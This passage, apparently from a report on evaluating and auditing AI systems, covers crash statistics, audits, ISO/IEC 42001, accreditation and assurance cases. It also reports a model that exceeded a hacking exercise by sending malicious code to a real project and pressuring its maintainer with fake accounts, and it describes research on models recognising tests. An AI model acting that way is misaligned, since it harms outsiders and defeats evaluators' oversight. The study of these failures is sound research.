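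Waymo compares its cars with the rate of police-reported crashes among ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, which favours Waymo, the reduction would still be about 74%.

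The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The comparison can therefore show whether Waymo makes streets safer than they are now, but not whether it drives as well as a careful person. Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes, tried to account for this. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

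Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can check the figures, but a company's account of its own safety still needs an outside comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made one for about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers cleaned the federal crash data by removing duplicates and about a quarter of the reported crashes, including some that were not real crashes. That left 736 crashes across several companies, and the researchers judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

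On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and different periods, and Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood may also matter.

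Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. It also pools every software version, so it measures the service's overall effect and cannot show that the latest version is safe. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release for that. The comparison doesn't settle the question of deaths either. Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

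Measuring through mass use meant that passengers and other road users had to take the risk before anyone knew its size. Even then, outsiders can calculate how often a company's cars crash only if the company publishes its mileage. US regulators require operators to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo provided its driverless mileage.

### Tests that stand in for use

Most AI developers have no outcome measure like injuries per million miles, so they rely heavily on tests before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on these tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Fixed sets of questions leave out much of the complexity of real work. As models improve, their scores bunch near the maximum, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Tests also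 miss risks that arise when people use a model for something new. Companies and governments still base important release decisions partly on the results.

A model's answers to questions about its own conduct are particularly easy to collect, but recent work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that they can be a poor proxy for what the model did. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model went beyond the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

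In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either asked the model about the maintainer or let it carry on with the task. When asked, it usually answered after about four edits that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. When left to carry on, it still attacked in every run after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

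An evaluator who had only asked questions would have missed this. Measuring the behaviour itself avoids the problem but takes much more work. In each run, the researchers had to simulate the software the model was using for up to 50 turns, then classify both the model's actions and its reasoning. Medicine faces a similar choice with surrogate endpoints, such as laboratory readings that stand in for survival, which are quicker to measure but sometimes misleading.

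### Averages and missing people

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, found that an average concealed large differences and that one age group was missing from the data. Agency staff turn an employer's request into search terms, run them on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the resulting profiles and send the employer a shortlist. The audit examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

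Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a statistically insignificant difference. An auditor who checked only these figures would have called the system fair, but for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the ratio was 0.79. Under US hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio was slightly above 1 for part-time jobs and the lowest-paid jobs, which helps explain why the overall figures looked balanced.

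The reasons for the differences are less clear. The dataset does not include qualifications, skills or work experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare women with equally qualified men. The audit also could not separate the platform's influence from the staff's, because the vendor did not share its matching method and the agency kept no record of the search terms. The agency does not systematically collect employers' final decisions, so even the reassuring figure for hires may be incomplete.

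People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the data. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while preparing the dataset. Whatever the reason, a success rate calculated from the data does not apply to this age group.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the audit found no record of retraining or of any deliberate effort to close it. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were applying for each vacancy. Halving everyone's chances would have cut the gap only to just over 3 points, so something else probably changed too, but the data do not show whether the agency became fairer or its candidates changed. A change of population can also make a system look worse,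 as when a widely used sepsis model did less well in new hospitals than its developer had reported.

Galdón-Clavell recommends measuring continuously and at every stage, which would reveal such changes much sooner than an occasional audit. The agency would have to collect more personal information, since 24% of its records lack gender. Results for small groups would still be unreliable. The audit found, for example, that the agency shortlisted only ten of its 285 non-binary entries (3.5%). Dividing the data more finely also produces false alarms, and testing 20 sectors at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one by chance. An agency can reduce false alarms by choosing its main comparisons in advance, but it might then miss a problem nobody thought to look for.

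### When software can recognise a test

Volkswagen set out to deceive its regulators, whereas the average in Barcelona could mislead without anyone deceiving the auditor. The US government tested new cars for emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

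Volkswagen sold nearly half a million of these cars in the United States before regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first clue when they fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads.

The emission limit was a performance rule, and such rules work badly if regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance well enough. The regulators cared about air pollution but measured a car's emissions on rollers, and anyone could learn the test procedure in advance. Companies can also legally exploit a difference between what regulators care about and what they measure, by designing a product to do well under test conditions and paying less attention to everything else.

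Road tests are harder to game than laboratory tests, but they are less precise because traffic, weather and driving style vary. When the European Union began requiring road tests in 2017, it at first let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly to allow for measurement error. A regulator can also keep some tests secret, or buy cars from dealers and test them unannounced. Firms then have more reason to perform well in all conditions, but they find it harder to check beforehand whether they comply.

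Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but AI models can learn to do so without anyone intending it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do.

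Järviniemi and colleagues met this problem when they tried to find out whether the July incident was an isolated case. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while among Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer models were also much more likely to reason that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from a better ability to spot tests. Even without this problem, no failures in 100 independent exercises would only rule out failure rates above about 3%.

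A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it would be in use, if it acts on the belief that nothing is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so its score is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 had described the real people it was attacking as simulated.

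Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour less than one might fear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that stated they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also describes a possible remedy, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations, the numbers it computes while working, so that it behaved during the test as it would with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which a developer may not want to give outside evaluators.

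More realistic tests are another remedy, but the July test was realistic enough to involve real people. Simulations protect outsiders, though they give a model more signs that the situation is artificial. Watching models in actual use avoids this problem, but by then any harm is real. Sometimes evaluators cannot get a result worth reporting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of an advanced model because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested. The evaluator was probably right to decline, but that left the developer without an independent opinion on how the model would behave.

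## Checking documents, management systems and controls

An auditor can examine how the provider decided to release a model even when test results are hard to interpret, for example because the model recognises that it is being tested. The evidence comes from documents, system logs and interviews. For the triage tool, the auditor would compare what the vendor's procedures require with what its staff did.

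### What a process check examines

An auditor of an AI provider usually wants to see six kinds of record. For the triage vendor, they might look like this.

| Record | What it should contain | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | Where the training and test data came from, who labelled them, known gaps | Trace some cases back to the hospital that supplied them |
| Model documentation | Intended use, limits, version, test results | Rerun a reported test on the version now on sale |
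| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, for whom, and what the vendor does about it | Compare it with the complaints that later came in |
| Change control | Every change to the model, who approved it and on what evidence | Compare the approvals with the log of installed versions |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person for each decision | Ask that person what they decided last month |
| Incident handling | Harms and near misses, their causes and the fixes | Follow one complaint from the first phone call to the fix |

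The auditor learns most by following one event through several of these records. If a hospital reports that the tool keeps rating elderly patients with sepsis as non-urgent, the vendor should find the cause, revise its risk assessment, add a test and release a new version. A vendor that only logged the complaint is not learning from the incidents it records.

This work should continue whoever is in charge, and a management system is the set of policies, objectives and routines that keeps it going. Many manufacturers have a quality management system, often based on ISO 9001, to make sure their products consistently meet customers' requirements. The equivalent standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published as *Information technology* (2023).

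ISO/IEC 42001 requires top managers to write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess its risks and its AI systems' effects on individuals and society, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. The clauses have the same numbers and titles as those in ISO's other management standards, so a vendor with a quality management system can add the AI parts to it. An annex lists 38 controls, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. An organisation may leave some out but must explain why in a "statement of applicability". Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) lists other documents an organisation would typically keep, including impact assessments, records of staff competence, event logs and internal audit reports.

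The organisation itself decides which parts of its work the management system covers and which risks are acceptable. The standard does not set a maximum error rate for a triage tool. Two vendors could therefore hold the same certificate and tolerate very different numbers of missed emergencies, so a hospital should ask for the scope and the risk criteria as well as the certificate.

European standards bodies adopted the standard unchanged in March 2026. ISO (2025) had already issued a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against the original.

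### From criteria to an opinion

The auditor and the client first agree on the criteria, which may come from a standard, a contract, a law or the vendor's own procedures. They also agree on the scope, which is the products, teams and dates that the audit covers. A narrow scope can make a certificate nearly worthless, for example if the audit covers the vendor's customer support but not the team that trains the model.

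Much of the work concerns controls, which ISO/IEC defines as measures that maintain or modify risk. It adds that controls do not always have the intended effect. Suppose the triage vendor has a rule that no version with a failed test goes to hospitals unless the safety lead has signed off on the failure. The auditor has to find out whether the rule would reduce the risk if everyone followed it, and whether everyone did.

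To judge the design, the auditor picks one release and goes through it with the people involved, from the first test to the installation in hospitals. The rule could be weak in several ways. Developers may be able to delete a failing test or lower the pass mark, so that no test fails and nobody has to sign. Urgent fixes may skip the rule. The safety lead may report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, or may see how many tests failed but not which patients they concern. In a better design, the software would block the release until the signature is in place, and a second person would have to approve any change to the tests.

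People can stop following even a well-designed rule when they are busy, so the auditor also checks whether they followed it over the whole period, such as a year. The auditor should sample releases from the log of what the vendor installed, because a sample from the folder of signed forms would miss any release that went out without a signature.

If the log contains 80 releases with at least one failed test, the auditor might pick 25 at random. If 8 of the 80 went out without a proper sign-off, the sample would miss all eight only 4% of the time. If there were four such releases, it would miss them all 22% of the time, and if there were only one, it would miss it 69% of the time. A clean sample of this size is good evidence that the vendor usually follows the rule, but not that it always does. Where one bad release could kill someone, the auditor should use software to match all 80 releases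 with their signatures, and use the sample to read the reasons and interview the people who gave them.

If two of the 25 signatures are dated after the release, a useful finding states the rule, what happened instead, the cause and the possible consequence. The cause matters a lot because the problem is easy to fix if the safety lead was on holiday without a deputy, but hard if developers regard the signature as a formality. The finding should also mention that two lapses in 25 suggest about six in 80.

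The auditor then gives an opinion, the part most readers rely on. Kim and colleagues borrow from financial auditing and use four grades: too little access to judge, practice below the industry's baseline, baseline practice without evidence of best practice, and best practice. A separate grade for poor access is useful because an auditor who saw very little might otherwise report finding no problems. The grades are based on a long list of equally weighted items, which is more doubtful. For a triage tool, missing sign-offs on failed tests should count for more than a vague business case.

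The opinion should also state the date or period it covers. Auditors of computing services issue "Type 1" reports, which cover the design of controls on one day, and "Type 2" reports, which also cover whether the controls operated over a period of months. A buyer who receives only a Type 1 report does not know whether the controls operated in practice.

### Whether good process predicts good results

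All this work is worthwhile only if organisations with good procedures get better results. Kim and colleagues assume they do, but researchers in other fields have tried to find out.

US hospitals can qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, by paying an independent organisation such as the Joint Commission to accredit them or by having a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared about 4.2 million admissions at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 state-inspected ones, adjusting for patients' illnesses and for the hospitals' size, type and location. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. For six kinds of surgery, the rate was 2.4%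 in both groups. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for the medical conditions (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but their patients rated them slightly lower.

Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. The difference of 0.4 percentage points had a P value of 0.03, above the threshold of 0.0125 that they had sensibly set because they were making four main comparisons. But the study does not rule out a benefit of that size, and four fewer deaths per thousand patients would be worth having. Both groups of hospitals in the study were inspected, and both kinds of inspector look mainly at structure and process. The results therefore bear on whether it matters who inspects a hospital, not on what would happen without inspection.

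Which organization inspects a hospital seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of the Joint Commission and its rival DNV, found a significant difference in only one of 24 outcomes, about what chance would produce.

Pellegrini (2019), replying to Lam and colleagues, cited 170 published articles with statistical analyses, of which 79% favoured accreditation or certification. Pellegrini also argued that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That argument is fair, but the count is less persuasive because it does not show how large the benefits were. According to Lam and colleagues, much of the earlier research also measured structures and processes that the Joint Commission emphasises and inspects.

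Fewer studies look at patients' outcomes, but they still mostly favour accreditation. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 of them. Fifteen reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Some reported fewer deaths at hospitals that complied closely with the standards. But a well-run hospital will probably comply more closely and lose fewer patients whether or not the standards do any good. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation. Staffing and the mix of patients had not changed significantly, but treatment may have improved for other reasons.

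Research on companies has the same difficulty. A 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies by David Levine and Michael Toffel matched adopters of ISO 9001 with similar non-adopters. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. These results are good for the companies and their staff, but they don't show whether customers got better products.

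The most encouraging evidence comes from 14 US states that required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* an early finding by the economist Lori Bennear that factories under these laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories elsewhere. Bennear's full 2007 study of just over 31,000 factories also found larger reductions under the laws. These results are surprising because at least one of the states, Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out their plans. One explanation is that planning made managers look for savings they would not otherwise have spent time finding.

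Other schemes that Coglianese and Nash describe achieved less. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme launched in 1998 and showed reductions since 1992, but many of the improvements came before it began. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted reported better results on energy, recycling and spills than those without one, but not on other measures.

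It is hard to tell whether good results come from the management system or from the people who chose it. In Coglianese and Nash's summary of a conference, one participant called a formal system an "epiphenomenon", meaning that the motives that lead a firm to adopt it would have led the firm to cut pollution anyway. Another thought that firms do better when they adopt a system because they want to manage themselves well than when they adopt it under pressure. If that is right, buyers can learn more about a vendor from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while certification is voluntary. A law requiring every vendor to have one might improve the careless vendors a little, but buyers could no longer use the certificate to identify the careful ones.

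### An experiment on who pays the auditor

An audit is useful only if the auditor reports accurately. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors did so in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit with the state regulator. An audit firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory,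 the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements at that price.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
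- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had a sample of these factories back-checked, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

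Under the old system, many of the reports were false. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the drop cannot be explained by better auditors choosing the new system. But some cheating continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

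Factories under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports probably affected the dirtiest factories most because those factories risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over it.

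The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Part of it comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though the pollution auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began. It was also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

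In every audit market they knew of, the organisation under audit hired the auditor, and a vendor that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally picks and pays its certifier too. A regulator or a group of hospitals could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Back-checks would be harder to copy, because two people may honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment is thorough, whereas they can measure the same chimney or rerun the same software test and compare results.

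### When checks become ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and the public feels reassured whether or not the work improves. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in how US employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what they had to do, so they set up anti-discrimination offices, policies and complaints procedures. Courts came to accept these as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

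ISO/IEC 42001 is open to both criticisms. An auditor who knows little emergency medicine may not notice that the triage vendor's risk assessment leaves out the main risk. According to the standard's introduction, an organisation that conforms to it "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", which is not the same as evidence that its products are safe. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, point out that management rules work best when the regulator can evaluate the firm's plans. For AI, the regulator would need different experts for triage, lending and recruitment.

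Defenders of process checks can reply that even a ritual check may do some good. A factory manager who writes a pollution plan only because the state demands it may still discover a cheaper and cleaner method. A company that appoints a safety lead to satisfy an auditor then has someone whose job is to raise safety problems. Gujarat's audits were unreliable for years until the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, which suggests that the main problem was the incentives, not auditing itself. The critics are probably right about many existing checks, but that is a better reason to redesign them than to give them up.

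An inspector still has to tell whether a particular company's process works or exists only on paper. The best sign that a control works is that it has stopped something. At the triage vendor, the inspector could ask which release the safety lead last refused or delayed, and what happened next. If the safety lead approved all 80 releases that had failed tests, then either the failures were trivial or the signature is a formality. The written reasons should help to settle which, because someone who had thought about the failures would probably discuss particular tests and patients rather than paste the same sentence 80 times.

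If most of the documents date from the fortnight before the audit, staff probably wrote them for the auditor. Records kept during the work are uneven and contain mistakes and corrections. An inspector should also be suspicious of a vendor whose versions keep scoring just above the pass mark, just as the false readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. An incident log without any minor incidents usually means that people are not reporting them. Developers who follow a release rule every week should be able to explain it without looking it up, and they often know how to get round it.

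A vendor that knows these signs can imitate some of them, for instance by having the safety lead refuse a harmless release every few months. The inspector could make this harder by visiting unannounced and by rerunning some of the vendor's tests, say a random fifth, to check whether the safety lead had seen the same failures. The hospital can also pick ten errors that its nurses reported and ask the vendor to show where each one appears in its incident log and what changed as a result. The vendor cannot easily prepare for this because it does not know which ten the hospital will choose.

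## Combining both kinds of evidence in one argument

The hospital now has test results for the triage tool and its own findings about how the vendor works, and it has to decide what conclusions they support together. Makers of railway systems, cars and, increasingly, medical devices present this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case.

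Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy. A top claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims or on evidence, and each step needs a reason why the lower level supports the one above.

Combining all the evidence in one argument can reveal problems that no specialist has checked for. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by US Defense Department staff, gives the example of a robot. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither has checked whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously. The paper proposes requiring all the specialists to tie their evidence to one top claim, that the system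 will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope without unacceptable risk.

### A case for the triage tool

The hospital's top claim might be that nurses can use version 4.2 on adults arriving at this emergency department without unacceptable risk. A small case for this claim could have five branches.

| Sub-claim | Kind of evidence | What the hospital would need | An objection that could defeat it |
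|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous error" covers the harms that matter | Process | A hazard analysis by emergency doctors, compared with past complaints | It ignores patients who deteriorate after six hours |
| The tool makes such errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases | Results | A test on consecutive arrivals, with outcomes from their records | Some patients die after transfer, so their deaths are missing |
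| The version in use is the one the hospital tested | Process | Installation logs matched with approvals | Urgent fixes bypass the log |
| Nurses do not make worse decisions with the tool | Results | Nurses' final urgency levels with and without it | Nurses copy the tool when they are busy |
| The hospital will notice if the error rate rises | Both | Monthly counts, and a named person who can switch the tool off | Nobody has ever tried switching it off |

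The branches depend on each other. If the third sub-claim fails, the second no longer applies to the software the hospital's nurses are using. Bloomfield and Rushby also insist that the argument lead from measurements to a useful conclusion. The vendor's test on 30,000 cases is a measurement. To conclude from it that the tool rarely misses critically ill patients at this hospital, the hospital needs reasons to think the test cases resemble its own patients.

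In engineering, a defeater is an objection that could overturn a claim or the step from evidence to claim. For example, the hospital's count may miss patients who die after transfer. The hospital could get the other hospitals' records and count again, which would answer or confirm the objection. If it cannot get them, it could restrict the claim to patients it can follow, or record the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

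Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no credible new information should change the verdict of a finished case. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving cars, objects that such an argument will always have gaps because nobody can predict everything that happens on an open road. They reply that whoever writes the case can record the gaps in it, and somebody must then monitor them or accept the risk. This works for doubts that people have thought of, but is much less useful for those they haven't.

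### How process evidence can replace some testing

An assurance case can also use arithmetic. Suppose evidence about the vendor's process justifies 90% confidence that the tool makes a dangerous error in 1 case in 100,000. If the process failed, the rate is 1 in 1,000. The hospital then tests the tool on 3,000 independent cases and finds no dangerous errors.

A good tool would produce that result 97% of the time and a bad one about 5% of the time. Bayes' theorem combines these figures with the starting chances:

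P(bad | no errors) = (0.1 × 0.999^3000) / (0.1 × 0.999^3000 + 0.9 × 0.99999^3000)

After 3,000 clean cases, the chance of the bad case is about 0.6%. If the hospital had started from 50%, the same test would have left a 4.9% chance, and reaching 0.6% would have taken about 5,200 clean cases. The process evidence therefore reduced the number of clean cases needed by about 2,200. But with one dangerous error among the 3,000 cases, the chance of the bad case would have been 36% instead of 0.6%, so a few bad results can outweigh favorable process evidence.

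The saving depends entirely on the 90%, which an uninformative audit cannot justify. Suppose half of all vendors have a sound process. If an audit passes 90% of sound vendors and 10% of careless ones, a vendor who passes has a 90% chance of being sound. If it passes 95% of sound vendors and 80% of careless ones, a pass raises the chance only from 50% to 54%. If it passes both equally often, as may happen when the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, the chance stays at 50%.

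To find the pass rates, somebody would have to follow many audited tools and count their errors. How much process evidence should count therefore depends on outcome evidence from earlier systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest getting the starting figure in much the same way, from the share of similar systems with similar checks that proved sound after long use. AI vendors rarely have such a history.

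Without one, the figure is little more than an opinion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually supported their method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. The triage calculation is open to the same criticism, so before relying on the result, the hospital should check how it changes with the starting figure.

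### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

The calculation also considered only two possible error rates. If the bad rate were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the clean test would leave a 5.9% chance of the bad case, about ten times the earlier figure, because a tool that fails less often is more likely to pass the test. Analysts normally assign a probability to every possible rate instead, but few people can justify all those probabilities, and when failures are rare, the exact choice can determine the answer.

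Since about 2011, Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the tool meets a target. The method then gives the least favourable result from all the sets of probabilities consistent with that statement.

Zhao and colleagues proved that, for a claim that the failure rate is below some limit, the worst case has only two possible rates. If the test finds no failures, one rate is at the target and the other is just above the limit, where a bad tool is hardest to detect. The following numbers use a target of 1 in 100,000 and the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000.

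| Confidence that the tool meets the target, before testing | Failure-free cases needed for 95% confidence that it is within the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

The simple formula for failure-free tests gave about 30,000. Good process evidence could therefore save the hospital more than two-thirds of the testing, but if the hospital admits that it knows little, it would need extra testing. However, "95% confidence" in the simple formula means that a tool outside the limit would pass by luck at most 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this tool is within the limit.

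Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars, which the simple formula requires to drive 275 million miles without a death. Someone already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million such miles, and someone only 10% confident would need 476 million.

They also calculated how much a system's test record counts after an update. If the old version has driven those 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original test because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the target, but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse. For the triage vendor, this is an argument for strict change control,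 since any doubt about an update means testing on more new cases.

The word "conservative" can mislead, though. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a set of assumptions is cautious only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of observations. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show how much this can matter by modelling a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Before any failure occurred, it made no difference whether the log distinguished the two. After one failure, an analysis that ignored the distinction could require about a thousandth as many failure-free decisions to restore confidence as one that included it. Under weaker starting assumptions,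 the more detailed analysis never restored confidence.

A hospital could easily make this mistake by logging that a nurse overruled the tool but not whether the nurse moved the patient up or down the queue. If the details are lost, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible mix of failures and using the lowest.

### Trusting the AI as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to argue against resting very strong claims on AI components. They first point out that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. Testing alone therefore can't establish failure rates as low as aviation's.

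Engineers can avoid this problem with aircraft software by examining its design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Ten thousand failure-free hours of testing could then support a small fleet's first year of use, totaling 100,000 hours, and experience from that year could support the next.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this chain breaks for AI at the point where engineers examine the design. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical weights until it does well on the training examples, but nobody can inspect those weights and explain why the network must also do well on new cases. Engineers therefore have little basis for high confidence before testing.

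Fixing each failure when it appears may not help much either, as an example they take from Koopman illustrates. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which shows up once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults, each of which shows up once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% in the second.

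They conclude that designers should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards. An AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a fixed area is the easiest case. Conventional navigation software can check the drone's position and steer it back if it reaches the boundary. Engineers can verify that software in the usual way, so the claim that the drone stays inside doesn't depend on the AI.

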